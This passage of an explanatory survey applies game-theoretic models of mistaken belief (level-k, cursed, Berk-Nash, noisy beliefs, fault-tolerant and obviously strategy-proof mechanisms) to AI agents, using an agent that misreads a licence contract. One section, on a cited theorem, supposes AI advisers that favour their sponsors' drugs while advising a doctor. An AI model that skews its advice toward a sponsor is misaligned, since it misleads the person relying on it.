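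Analysts can also make the model fit by changing what they assume about level 0. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues fitted, many people chose a Nash strategy that no number of steps of reasoning leads to. They note that the model would fit these choices if some level-0 players chose that strategy. But if analysts can adjust the starting point after seeing the data, the model becomes hard to refute, which was Haile and colleagues' complaint about QRE.

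The natural starting point for level 0 is even less clear for AI agents. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted both models to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and four other language models. It kept random choice at level 0, so its estimated levels depend on that assumption.

A player may also form false beliefs about the others because of what it gets to see. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models players who mostly see others who reason about as deeply as they do. A step-*k* player multiplies the true share of step-*h* players by *p*^(*k* − *h*), where *p* measures how representative its view is. Setting *p* to 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy, and letting it shrink to zero gives level-k. With *p* = 0.5 and τ = 1.5, a step-2 player guesses 25, between the two models' answers. When the view is narrow enough, moderate reasoners can beat the deepest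 ones. Whoever runs a marketplace can change *p*, for instance by showing agents the whole leaderboard instead of a few neighbouring places, and so can correct this kind of false belief without needing better agents.

### Ignoring what others know: cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes players who know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Each player best-responds to the belief that, with probability χ (chi), the others act without regard to their private information. At χ = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium, and at χ = 1 each player sees no connection between the others' actions and their information.

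Their example is a used car at a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and agrees to sell only a lemon. A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers agree half the time but ignores that their agreement depends on the car's quality. It values the car at the average of $1,500, so it agrees to buy, and gets a lemon whenever the sale goes through. In general, the buyer thinks the car is a peach with probability χ/2, so it values the car at $1,500χ and buys if χ is above two thirds. The buyer has no private information, so its mistake isn't overconfidence in the usual sense of trusting one's own information too much.

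Experiments suggest that people make this mistake, and that feedback does little to correct it. Suppose that a firm is worth anything from 0 to 1 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer who doesn't know the value. The owner accepts any offer above the firm's value to them. An offer of 0.6 therefore buys firms worth 0.3 on average to their owners and 0.45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the buyer should offer nothing. A fully cursed buyer offers 0.375. In one experiment that Eyster and Rabin cite, most people offered between 0.5 and 0.75, more than even a fully cursed buyer would offer. In another, 20 rounds with feedback lowered the average offer only from 0.57 to 0.55.

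The same mistake produces the winner's curse, in which bidders for an item that is worth the same unknown amount to all of them overpay because they forget that the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Level-k reasoning is a rival explanation. A level-1 bidder thinks that others bid at random, and so learns nothing about the item's value from beating them. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) compares the two explanations.

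Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium when other players' information has no bearing on a player's own payoff. In the licence auction each firm has its own value, so B's agent bids 45 whatever its χ. But suppose that all three agents had to work out the length of the licence from the same clause. An agent that allowed for misreadings would realise that it is most likely to win when it has read a longer term than the others did, and would bid less. A cursed agent would not make this adjustment. Cursedness can therefore explain why an agent fails to guard against a misreading, but not why the misreading occurs.

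### Settling on the least bad theory: Berk-Nash equilibrium

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) let players be wrong about almost anything, including facts. Each player has a set of theories about how its actions lead to consequences, and the set may not include the true one. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player plays the best strategy given its belief, and that belief gives weight only to the theories that best fit what the player observes in equilibrium.

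Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of ln(*Q*(*y*) / *Q*θ(*y*)), where *Q*(*y*) is the true probability of an observation *y* and *Q*θ(*y*) is its probability under theory θ. A theory that matches the true probabilities exactly scores zero, and worse theories score higher. Esponda and Pouzo chose this measure because a player who updates by Bayes' rule eventually abandons any theory that scores higher than another in the player's set.

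Suppose that B's agent bids for a long series of licences, each worth 25 to B on average with some random variation. The agent is sure that every licence includes a valuable right of renewal, though none does, so it considers only two theories, that the average is 45 or that it is 35. It starts with 45, outbids A, pays 40 and sees returns of around 25. If the variation is normally distributed, the theory with the closer average fits the returns better, so the agent moves to 35. It then loses to A's bid of 40 and learns nothing more, so it keeps this theory even though it is also wrong. B no longer loses money, but A goes on paying 35 instead of 25. If the agent had ruled out anything below 45, B would have kept losing an average of 15 per licence.

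In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor never discovers a mistake, however much data they see. The instructor praises or criticises students after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so a poor one tends to precede a better one whatever the instructor does. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism improves the next performance and praise worsens it, and starts to criticise good performances too. If a dishonest verdict lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the performance's distance from average, Esponda and Pouzo's formula implies that the instructor criticises about 81% of performances, when the right figure is half.

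Wrong theories can also be harmless. Under a progressive income tax, a taxpayer who wrongly thinks every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate can still learn the correct rate at their own income and work the right amount. But someone who mistakes the average rate for the rate on the next dollar works too much.

Of all these models, Berk-Nash comes closest to describing B's agent. But it describes where learning ends, so it is of little use for an agent that sees a contract once or keeps no memory of the last one. It also excludes players whose every theory gives zero probability to something that happens, such as an agent that is certain of a nine-year term and then sees the licence expire after five. And an analyst has to know which theories the agent considers, which usually means already knowing about the misreading.

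### Beliefs scattered around the truth

In noisy belief equilibrium, Friedman's alternative to QRE, players best-respond to randomly mistaken beliefs about their opponents. A belief must be too high as often as it is too low, and must tend to move in the right direction when opponents change their behaviour. Suppose Row gets 4 from Up–Left, 1 from Down–Right and nothing otherwise. Up is the better choice whenever Row thinks the chance of Left is above 20%. If Column plays Left exactly 20% of the time, Row's belief is equally likely to be above or below 20%, so Row plays Up half the time. If Column plays Left more often, Row plays Up more often too.

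Friedman proves that noisy beliefs and regular QRE allow exactly the same behaviour in any single game of this matching-pennies type. They differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever a player believes. A player with noisy beliefs therefore never cooperates there, although people do. Friedman adds a fixed chance of a random slip to cover such cases.

On any one occasion, a player with a noisy belief is much like a confidently wrong agent, because it is sure of a false number and acts on it. But its errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, while a misreading can push the same way every time. Friedman also assumes that players draw their beliefs independently, whereas agents that run on the same model can share a misreading. Noisy beliefs concern only what opponents will do, so B's bid in the second-price auction stays at 45.

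### The models compared

Of these models, only Berk-Nash allows a player to be persistently wrong about the licence itself. The table compares each model with B's misreading. "Higher stakes" means every payoff in the game grows by the same factor.

| Model | What the player gets wrong | Do higher stakes make mistakes rarer? | Are mistakes independent across players? | Does the player know it may be wrong? |
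|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit QRE | Its choice of action, at random | Yes | Yes | It allows for others' mistakes, not its own |
| Trembling-hand perfection | Its choice of action, through very rare slips | No | Yes | It allows for others' slips, not its own |
| Level-k | How far others reason | No | No: players at the same level err alike | No |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Whether anyone reasons as far as it does | No | No: players at the same step err alike | Unsure which lower step it faces, but sure that nobody matches it |
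| Cursed equilibrium | What others' actions reveal | No | No: equally cursed players with the same information err alike | No |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | How consequences follow from actions | No | No: players with the same theories and evidence err alike | It may hesitate between its theories, but never doubts them all |
| Noisy belief equilibrium | How often others choose each action | No | Yes | No |
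| B's agent misreading the contract | The length of the licence | No | No, if the agents share a model | Hardly |

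## Guarantees when mistakes are small or reasoning is shallow

Economists have proved theorems about mechanisms for players who make small random mistakes or reason only a few steps ahead. Nearly all assume that players know their own values. B's agent does not, because it thinks a licence worth 25 is worth 45. At most, such a theorem can guarantee that the agent will report 45 honestly and that the mechanism will choose the outcome that would be right if the licence were worth 45.

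### Noise that vanishes

Suppose the best outcome depends on facts that the players know but the designer doesn't. A social choice rule lists the acceptable outcomes for every possible set of facts. A mechanism implements the rule if, whatever the facts are, its equilibria produce all of the acceptable outcomes and no others.

Tumennasan (2011), in *To Err is Human*, applied this test to the limits of logit QRE as the precision λ goes to infinity. When λ is high enough, every logit equilibrium is close to one of these limits, so a mechanism that passes the test should produce an acceptable outcome most of the time.

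The theorem guarantees that some mechanism implements a rule if these conditions hold. There must be at least three players, each with a set of worst outcomes, such as ending up with nothing, that stays the same whatever the facts are. The rule must never prescribe any player's worst outcome. It must also satisfy quasimonotonicity. For example, if the rule lets B buy the licence for 40 when it runs for nine years but not when it runs for five, some player must have an alternative that it likes less than this sale if the term is nine years, and at least as much if the term is five. Walking away is such an alternative for B, which gains 5 from the sale if the term is nine years and loses 15 if it is five.

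In Tumennasan's mechanism, every player reports the facts and names an outcome. If all the reports agree and the outcome fits them, that outcome happens. If one player disagrees with the others, the mechanism normally picks the dissenter's worst outcome. The exception is a dissenter who accuses the others of lying and asks for the right kind of alternative, as B would by asking to walk away. That request leaves B worse off if the others are telling the truth, but not if they are lying.

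An honest agreement is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who departs from it is worse off. Logit QRE can approach every strict equilibrium, but not an equilibrium in which exactly one player has a second, equally good action, because a logit player splits its choices evenly between equally good actions. Further rules eliminate false agreements that leave several players indifferent. The theorem covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises, and it gives no figure for how high λ must be.

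Even a rare misreading defeats this mechanism. Suppose A's and C's agents report five years and B's agent sincerely reports nine. B's agent isn't accusing anyone in the permitted way, so the mechanism picks B's worst outcome although everybody was honest. If all three agents run on the same model and all read nine years, their reports agree, so the mechanism accepts the false term. Tumennasan contrasts this approach with Eliaz's fault-tolerant implementation, in which a few players may behave in any way but the rest make no mistakes.

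### Play that favours better actions

Even when λ goes to infinity, the designer must still assume the logit formula. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, assume much less. They ask when every Nash equilibrium that payoff-monotone play can approach leads to the intended outcome in a direct mechanism, where players report their values or preferences.

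A rule is non-bossy if no player can change the outcome without changing its own payoff. Velez and Brown prove that the direct mechanism works, whatever prior beliefs the players share, if and only if the rule is both strategy-proof and non-bossy.

In the smallest case of top trading cycles, a standard rule for exchanging things without money, two people each prefer the other's house. Each names a house, and they swap if each names the other's. Naming the preferred house is a dominant strategy, but both people naming their own house is also a Nash equilibrium, and a bad one, since neither can bring about a swap alone. Payoff-monotone play cannot get close to this equilibrium, because each person names the preferred house at least half the time, so the other does worse by not doing the same.

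The general argument has the same two steps. First, payoff-monotone players report honestly with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible reports. So if a lie would leave a player worse off against honest rivals in some situation the player considers possible, it lowers the player's expected payoff and cannot be part of an equilibrium. Second, the remaining lies do not hurt the liar, and under a non-bossy rule such lies do not affect anyone else either.

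The second-price auction is strategy-proof but bossy. If all three firms know one another's values, B knows that it will lose to A's bid of 40. B loses whether it bids 5 or 39, but A pays 20 in the first case and 39 in the second. Some of the equilibria that payoff-monotone play can approach therefore have the wrong price, although the item still goes to a bidder with the highest value. The price is right again if every bidder thinks that every combination of rival values is possible, because B's bid of 39 would then sometimes win at a loss. When values are whole numbers, it is enough for each bidder to consider it possible that the highest rival value is one unit below its own, and also possible that it is one unit above.

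Laboratory data support this. Velez and Brown reanalysed a second-price experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, in which people bid with the same values under two conditions. When bidders knew only their own values, 68% of bids were honest and the price equalled the second-highest value in 67% of auctions. When they knew everyone's values, these figures fell to 51% and 37%, and losing bidders pushed average revenue 7.4% above the second-highest value. The winner's value still averaged at least 95% of the highest value in both conditions. However, the theory does not predict the size of the difference, because it rules out any lie that would hurt the bidder against even one very unlikely rival value, while real bidders may keep telling a lie that so rarely hurts them.

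The positive half of the theorem still holds under spite, rounding and the effects of wording, provided that players report honestly some of the time and play is close to equilibrium. An agent B that misreads one contract in ten meets the first condition. If A bids 40 and the misreading leads B to bid 45, B fails the second, because that bid loses 15 and no equilibrium strategy includes it. If the misreading had led B to bid 39 instead, B would have lost nothing, and nobody could have distinguished the mistake from a losing bidder's costless lie.

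### What noise costs

Results about limits do not tell a deployer how much a player with a given λ loses. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a simple bound. A logit player that chooses among *n* actions loses on average at most

ln(*n*) / λ

compared with always choosing the action it believes is best. To see why, write *Z* for the sum in the logit formula's denominator. The formula then gives *u*(*a*) = (ln P(*a*) + ln *Z*) / λ for every action. Averaging over the player's choices gives an expected payoff of (ln *Z* − *H*) / λ, where *H* is the entropy −Σ P(*a*) ln P(*a*). Since ln *Z* is at least λ times the best payoff, the player loses at most *H*/λ, and the entropy of *n* options never exceeds ln(*n*).

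With two possible bids and λ = 0.1, the bound is 6.9. The actual average loss never exceeds 2.8, because a logit player rarely makes expensive mistakes. The average loss has no such ceiling for the agent that misreads one contract in ten. It is 1.5 if the mistake costs 15, and 15 if the mistake costs 150.

The bound also measures losses against the player's own beliefs. After the misreading, an agent with a very high λ almost always bids 45, so its measured loss is close to zero while B loses 15.

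Collina and colleagues use the bound to study a person who consults several AI advisers with different aims. Suppose each drug company sponsors one AI system and a doctor consults them all. Every system aims for the patient's recovery but favours its sponsor's drug. These biases can cancel out, so that a weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the doctor's own. Let ε be the largest remaining gap between that average and the doctor's aims, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. If the doctor reports beliefs honestly and chooses by the logit formula, in every equilibrium among the advisers the doctor's payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of 2ε, ln(*n*)/λ for noise, and a term for errors in the doctor's beliefs.

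The term for false beliefs is the weak part. It shrinks only if the conversation moves the doctor's beliefs towards the truth. The theorem ensures this by assuming that everyone starts from the same correct prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and holds information that overlaps in a particular way. The term also grows with λ, since a player who reacts more sharply to payoffs also reacts more sharply to misjudged ones. With two actions and a 5% chance that the conversation fails, the formula requires more than 10²² rounds to keep both the noise term and the main part of the belief term at 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. More conversation also won't help if every adviser has misread the same document.

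Persuasion is another setting where random choice does only limited harm. A sender who knows the facts commits in advance to a rule for what to disclose, and a receiver then decides what to do. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) assume that the receiver chooses between two actions by the logit formula and that the sender doesn't know λ. If the sender cares only about which action the receiver takes, a single disclosure rule guarantees the sender at least half the payoff possible with knowledge of λ, whatever λ is.

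Suppose a third of a seller's products are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller recommends every good product and half of the bad ones, and admits that the rest are bad. A recommended product is then equally likely to be good or bad, so a logit buyer is indifferent and buys it half the time at any λ. No other rule could sell more than twice as many of those products. When products come in many qualities, the guarantee holds only if the seller reveals the exact quality of each product it doesn't recommend. If the sender's payoff depends on the facts as well as on the receiver's action, no disclosure rule guarantees any fixed share of the best payoff at every λ.

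The guarantee of one half depends on the buyer being indifferent, which requires correct beliefs. Suppose a buyer's agent is sure that only a fifth of the products are good. It thinks a recommended product is good with probability one third, and expects to lose a third of a unit by buying. At λ = 30, it buys about 0.005% of recommended products instead of half of them. Among agents with this false belief, more precise ones buy less often and so hurt the seller more.

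### A scheme that a small doubt destroys

Some mechanisms fail if there is any chance that someone has misread something. The best-known examples are multi-stage schemes of the kind John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed in 1988. They rely on subgame-perfect play, meaning that players choose optimally at every stage, including stages they expect never to reach.

Suppose a seller has agreed to sell B the licence for whatever it is worth to B, either 45 or 25. Both know the value, but a court could not establish it. B first announces a value. If B says 45, it pays 45. If B says 25, the seller can accept 25 or challenge. After a challenge, B pays a fine of 20 and then chooses between buying at 40 and leaving without the licence. If B buys, the seller receives the price and the fine. If B leaves, the seller also pays a fine of 20.

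This works well when both sides are certain of the value. If the licence is worth 45 and B says 25, the seller knows B will still want to buy at 40. The seller therefore challenges and collects 60 instead of 25, and B loses 15. B does better by telling the truth and breaking even. If the licence is worth 25, B would leave after a challenge, so the seller doesn't make one.

Now suppose that each side has a very small, equal and independent chance of misreading the contract, and that the two values were equally likely to begin with. Honest reporting by B is then no longer an equilibrium, however small that chance is. If B did report honestly, a seller that had read 45 and heard 25 would have to conclude that B had read 25. Even if B learned from a challenge that the seller had read 45, the two readings would cancel out, and B would value the licence at 35 on average. B would refuse to pay 40,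 and the seller would owe a fine. The seller therefore wouldn't challenge, so B could say 25 after reading 45 and save 20.

In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved that arbitrarily small doubts can give a bad equilibrium to every such mechanism for a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires an acceptable outcome to remain acceptable unless some player comes to prefer an alternative to it. The pricing rule violates it. A sale at 25 is acceptable when the licence is worth 25. When the licence is worth 45, that sale is only more attractive to B, but the rule requires a price of 45.

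In an experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), many buyers lied even when both sides knew the value, and lies became more frequent and more persistent when there was a little uncertainty. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines also provoked retaliation. When sellers rightly challenged buyers, the buyers often rejected the offer that would have paid them most, which hurt the seller. This supports the view that these schemes are fragile, but the cause here is anger rather than doubt, and AI agents may not share that anger.

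For a deployer, the theorem means that B's agent can cause trouble even if it misreads nothing, because it is enough that the seller thinks it might have misread something.

### Shallow reasoning does not free the designer

A level-k player has false beliefs about how others will play. *Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2016) gives the main result on whether a designer can use those beliefs to reach outcomes that are impossible in equilibrium, and the result is mostly negative.

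They require a mechanism to produce one particular outcome for each combination of players' values and information, whatever mixture of levels from 1 to some maximum *K* of at least 2 the players have. They prove that this is possible only if the outcomes are Bayesian incentive compatible, which means that honest reporting would be an equilibrium if players reported directly to the designer. Whenever a false report could change the outcome, honesty must also leave the player better off than lying, whereas ordinary incentive compatibility would allow the two to be equally good. Both conditions are necessary even if the designer can choose how level-0 players behave.

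The proof considers a level-2 player, which best-responds to level-1 opponents. When the player actually faces such opponents, the mechanism must produce the intended outcome. If the player copied the message it would have sent with a different value, it would get the outcome intended for that value. Its own message is a best response, so copying cannot make it better off, which is what incentive compatibility requires. The incentive must also be strict, because if copying were equally good, the player might do it and the outcome would sometimes be wrong.

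Ordinary strategy-proof rules can fail the strict version, because dominance allows ties. The condition is also sufficient if players think that a level-0 opponent reports honestly, because asking for values directly then works at every level. With independent private values, it is sufficient under many kinds of random level-0 play too, but the mechanisms that de Clippel and colleagues construct for this are odd. The designer uses a player's report only if it is marked, and otherwise draws a value at random. In one version, players mark a report by submitting the number zero with it, though de Clippel and colleagues warn that zero may stand out too much for people to believe that level-0 players choose their numbers at random. In auctions and bilateral trade, the mark can be built into the reported value, so players submit nothing else.

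If B's agent is sure that the licence is worth 45, the theorem treats 45 as the agent's value and guarantees that the agent has no reason to claim anything else.

### Why results on bilateral trade differ

The limits of level-k design are clearest when one seller trades with one buyer. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Ideally they trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism achieves this in equilibrium if participation is voluntary and nobody adds outside money.

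A double auction comes fairly close to the ideal. The buyer names a bid, the seller names an ask, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the equilibrium that Crawford (2018) discusses in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, they trade when *v* exceeds *c* by at least a quarter. They therefore trade 28% of the time, with an average gain of 0.14, compared with an ideal of 50% and 0.17.

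A level-1 buyer instead assumes the ask is uniformly random, so a bid of *b* earns *vb* − 3*b*²/4 on average, and the best bid is 2*v*/3. A level-1 seller similarly asks 2*c*/3 + 1/3. Two level-1 traders trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2, which happens 12.5% of the time. Level-2 traders expect these demanding offers and make less demanding ones. Under the strategies that de Clippel and colleagues derive, two level-2 traders reach a deal about 34% of the time, more often than in equilibrium.

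Neither outcome is incentive compatible. For example, a level-1 buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 1/3, which never exceeds a level-1 seller's ask, and would do better to bid like a buyer with a value of 0.75. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the same outcome at every combination of levels. The double auction's outcome differs for each combination. Crawford accepts this dependence on levels and studies how a designer can use it. If the designer knows both traders' levels, the standard methods work with adjustments. If not, according to de Clippel and colleagues, the only way to make honesty optimal at every level is to post a random price that each trader can accept or reject.

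Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, is much more optimistic and concludes that fully efficient trade is always possible with level-k traders, at least when there are finitely many values and costs. The main example has a seller whose cost is 2 or 6 and a buyer whose value is 3 or 7, with all combinations equally likely. Trade is efficient unless the value is 3 and the cost is 6. In equilibrium, a buyer with value 3 has to pay 3 and a seller with cost 6 has to receive 6, so the only price left to set is *p*, for a value of 7 and a cost of 2. A buyer with value 7 gains (8 − *p*)/2 on average from honesty and 2 from claiming a value of 3, so *p* can be at most 4. A seller with cost 2 gains (*p* − 1)/2 from honesty and 2 from claiming a cost of 6, so *p* must also be at least 5, which is impossible.

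Kneeland solves this by letting traders reveal their levels through the messages they choose and making the price depend on them. When the buyer's value is 7 and the seller's cost is 2, a level-2 buyer who meets a level-1 seller pays 3, and a level-2 seller who meets a level-1 buyer receives 6. Level-2 traders always expect to meet someone at level 1, so the buyer expects to pay 3 and the seller expects to receive 6. If two level-2 traders meet, they trade at 4.5, which is a worse deal than either expected.

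Kneeland can do this because an efficient outcome requires only that the good change hands, at any price both traders accept. de Clippel and colleagues require the mechanism to fix the whole outcome, including the price. Crawford lets the outcome vary with the traders' levels but allows them to report only a value, so they cannot signal their level.

| | May the price depend on levels? | What can traders report? | Is fully efficient trade possible? |
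|---|---|---|---|
| de Clippel and colleagues | No | Anything | Only where it is possible in equilibrium |
| Crawford | Yes | A value or cost | Only where it is possible in equilibrium |
| Kneeland | Yes | Messages that also reveal their level | Always |

Kneeland's mechanism relies on this optimism, and therefore on the designer's assumption about level 0. It includes a decoy message that no trader at level 1 or 2 ever sends, and that matters only because level-1 traders believe that level-0 traders send it as often as any other message. Without the seller's decoy, a level-1 buyer with a value of 7 would do best to claim a value of 3, and would miss the trade whenever the cost was 6. The mechanism also pays level-2 traders less than they expected each time they meet, so it may stop working with repeated use.

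Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, explains which features of level-k reasoning these results need. Even if players can expect almost anything of one another, Rubbini proves that a designer who wants one definite outcome for each set of values is still bound by incentive compatibility under a mild condition. The condition is that, for each player and each value, the model predicts at least one way of playing the mechanism in which that player would not gain by imitating someone with a different value. Nash equilibrium and level-k reasoning both satisfy this. If all the predicted ways of playing lead to the same outcome, a player who expects the wrong one of them still expects the right outcome, so false expectations give the designer no extra freedom. Efficient trade remains impossible in all such models when the designer insists on a definite price.

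Cursed equilibrium is an exception. Cursed players may overlook a profitable imitation, so a designer could in principle implement outcomes that are not incentive compatible. But Rubbini also assumes that the designer knows players' payoffs and their beliefs about one another's values, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is wrong about its own value without the designer knowing.

### Asking less of the players

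Designers can also choose mechanisms that require little reasoning. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2019) call a mechanism strategically simple if players can choose well using only their beliefs about others' values and the certainty that others are rational, without considering what others believe about them. Every strategy-proof mechanism qualifies, and so do some others, such as one where a seller names a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer doesn't need to predict anything, and the seller needs only an estimate of the buyer's value and confidence that the buyer will accept a good deal. A double auction isn't strategically simple, because the seller's best ask depends on the buyer's bid, which depends on what the buyer expects the ask to be.

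Two steps of reasoning are therefore enough when the seller names the price. A level-1 seller, who thinks the buyer accepts at random, names the highest price allowed, but sellers at level 2 and above choose sensibly. Letting the seller name the price still doesn't protect against a misreading, since B's agent would accept any price up to 45.

A bidder in a second-price auction has to work out that honesty is best against each possible set of rival bids. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced a stricter standard that removes this step. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a player might first depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every player.

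The sealed-bid auction fails. Suppose B knows that the licence is worth 25. Bidding 25 gains nothing at worst, while bidding 30 gains 25 at best, by winning against two bids of zero. Bidding 25 would also gain 25 in that case, but B has to compare bidding 25 with bidding 30 case by case to notice this.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and anyone who leaves cannot return. B, which values the licence at 25, earns nothing by leaving. When the price is 20, B can't lose by staying until 25, and once the price reaches 25, it can't gain by staying longer. B can see this without thinking about its rivals. The clock auction should still sell the licence to the same firm at practically the same price as the sealed-bid auction.

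Li also proves that an obviously dominant strategy is dominant in every game that offers the player the same choices and the same possible outcomes at each point. Obvious strategy-proofness is therefore one of the few guarantees that hold for an agent that is confident in a false belief, as long as the belief is about how the rules combine everyone's choices. An agent in a clock auction may be wrong about how its rivals' decisions affect the price and still have no reason to drop out early. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI agents bid better in clock auctions. Few rules outside auctions can offer this protection. Velez and Brown note that most of the rules that can are close to letting participants choose in order of priority, and that top trading cycles does not offer it.

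The clock doesn't correct the mistake about the contract, so B's agent stays in past 25, A leaves at 40, and B again loses 15. But B is never committed to more than the current price, so a deployer who had asked for an alert at 30 could still reread the contract and withdraw.

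## Guarantees when mistakes can be of any kind, and when agents share them

The guarantees for noisy and shallow players all assume that players go wrong in particular ways. Some mechanisms avoid that assumption by tolerating any behaviour from a few participants, so they can cover an agent that has misread a contract. But their guarantees hold only if the number of participants who are wrong at once stays within a limit, and agents that run on the same model can exceed it by making the same mistake.

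### What a dominant strategy secures

In the second-price auction for the licence, A's best bid is 40 whether B's agent bids 25, 45 or 4,500, so A's deployer doesn't need to know which models its rivals use or how reliable they are. A also can't lose money by bidding honestly, because it never pays more than 40. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, treat dominant strategies as the extreme case of fault tolerance, since they remain optimal even if all *n* − 1 other players behave arbitrarily.

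But this protects only A's choice of bid. B's bid of 45 still eliminates A's profit. If B's agent had instead erred in the other direction, thinking the licence ran for two years and bidding 10, A would still win, but the price would fall from 25 to C's bid of 20, so A would gain 5 and the seller would lose 5.

### Fault-tolerant implementation

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) uses the same auction to show why good incentives are not enough, since one overbid can send the item to the wrong bidder. Eliaz calls a player faulty if it has definite preferences, which the other players know, but fails to act on them. B's agent fits this description if the other firms know that the licence is worth only 25 to B. Up to *k* of the *n* players may be faulty. The designer and the non-faulty players know *k*, but not which players are faulty, how many actually are, or what they will do.

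In a *k*-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's action is a best response no matter what any *k* other players do, as long as the rest play their equilibrium actions. A sound player therefore doesn't need to predict who will make mistakes or what those mistakes will be. With *k* = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and with *k* = *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of players, it requires dominant strategies.

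Eliaz requires the fault-tolerant equilibria of a mechanism to produce exactly the outcomes the designer finds acceptable. The outcome must also stay acceptable if any *k* players abandon their equilibrium actions. The second-price auction does not meet the second requirement even with *k* = 1, because B alone can change the winner.

A suitable mechanism exists if there are at least three players, *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, and the designer's rule satisfies no veto power and *k*-monotonicity. No veto power means that an outcome is acceptable whenever at least *n* − 1 players rank it first. Under *k*-monotonicity, if a change in preferences makes an acceptable outcome *c* unacceptable, there must be an alternative *b* and a group of at least *k* + 1 players who all liked *c* at least as much as *b* before the change, and at least one of them must now prefer *b*. With *k* = 0, this is Maskin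 monotonicity.

A rule that accepts any outcome that some player ranks first fails the condition when *k* = 1. Suppose player 1 ranks *a* first and *b* second, while players 2 and 3 rank *b* first and *a* second. Both outcomes are acceptable. If player 1 comes to prefer *b*, then *a* is no longer acceptable, but only one player had ever liked *a* as much as *b*, and the condition requires two. The rule fails because a single player can keep an outcome acceptable, and that player may be faulty.

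Ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, since 3 is less than 10/2 − 1 = 4. In Eliaz's mechanism, each agent reports everyone's preferences, names an outcome and picks a whole number. Three rules then apply:

1. If at least seven agents make the same report and name the same outcome, and the outcome is acceptable under that report, it happens.
2. If exactly six do so, their outcome still happens, unless the other four all agree on an alternative that none of them would prefer if the majority's report were true. In that case the alternative happens.
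3. Otherwise, whoever picked the highest number chooses the outcome.

Three faulty agents cannot overturn an agreement among the other seven, and any four dissenters include at least one sound agent. The dissenters are also credible because they would have no reason to ask for their alternative if the majority were right.

Rule 2 also undermines false agreements. Suppose all ten agents report false preferences that make *c* look acceptable. By *k*-monotonicity, some agent truly prefers another outcome, *b*, to *c*, while at least three others would have no reason to want *b* according to the false reports. If those three were faulty and asked for *b*, the first agent would gain by joining them. Going along with *c* is therefore not a best response to everything three faulty agents might do, so the false agreement is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. Under rule 3, someone can always gain by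 naming a higher number unless nearly everyone already has their favourite outcome, in which case the no-veto-power condition makes that outcome acceptable.

Eliaz also gives a simpler mechanism for awarding a single item without payments. With ten firms and *k* = 3, the licence goes to any firm that at least seven agents name. B's agent, which thinks the licence is worth 45, names B. The other nine name A, and A gets it. The auction offered no such protection, but this mechanism relies on strong assumptions about the firms. They must know who values the licence most, and a firm that cannot have it must prefer that it go to that rival, or otherwise to nobody. Eliaz has in mind people competing for a prize such as an apartment, but commercial rivals are unlikely to have these preferences. The seller also earns nothing.

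A mechanism needs at least five participants to tolerate one faulty player, seven to tolerate two and nine to tolerate three, so the three firms in the licence auction would get no protection. A mechanism built for three faulty players may also fail when players know there are at most two.

Eliaz also concedes that if no player is faulty and each believes the same of the others, they may all go along with a false report, since nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. Eliaz considers such agreements unstable because players would have to predict one another's beliefs about possible faults. That argument is less convincing for ten copies of one model, which may all be sure that none of them is faulty.

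### Faults in computer networks and large games

Eliaz drew on computer science, where the standard problem is Byzantine agreement. A group of *n* soldiers must all attack or all retreat, but up to *t* of them are traitors who may send any messages they like. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) explains that the loyal soldiers can be sure of agreeing only if *t* is less than *n*/3. Ten soldiers can therefore tolerate three traitors, the same number as in Eliaz's mechanism, but a hundred can tolerate only 33, compared with 48 under Eliaz's limit.

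Later work added players who seek their own gain. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can deviate so that every member gains. It is *t*-immune if no deviation by up to *t* players can make any other player worse off. A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium is *t*-immune and stays *k*-resilient whatever *t* other players do.

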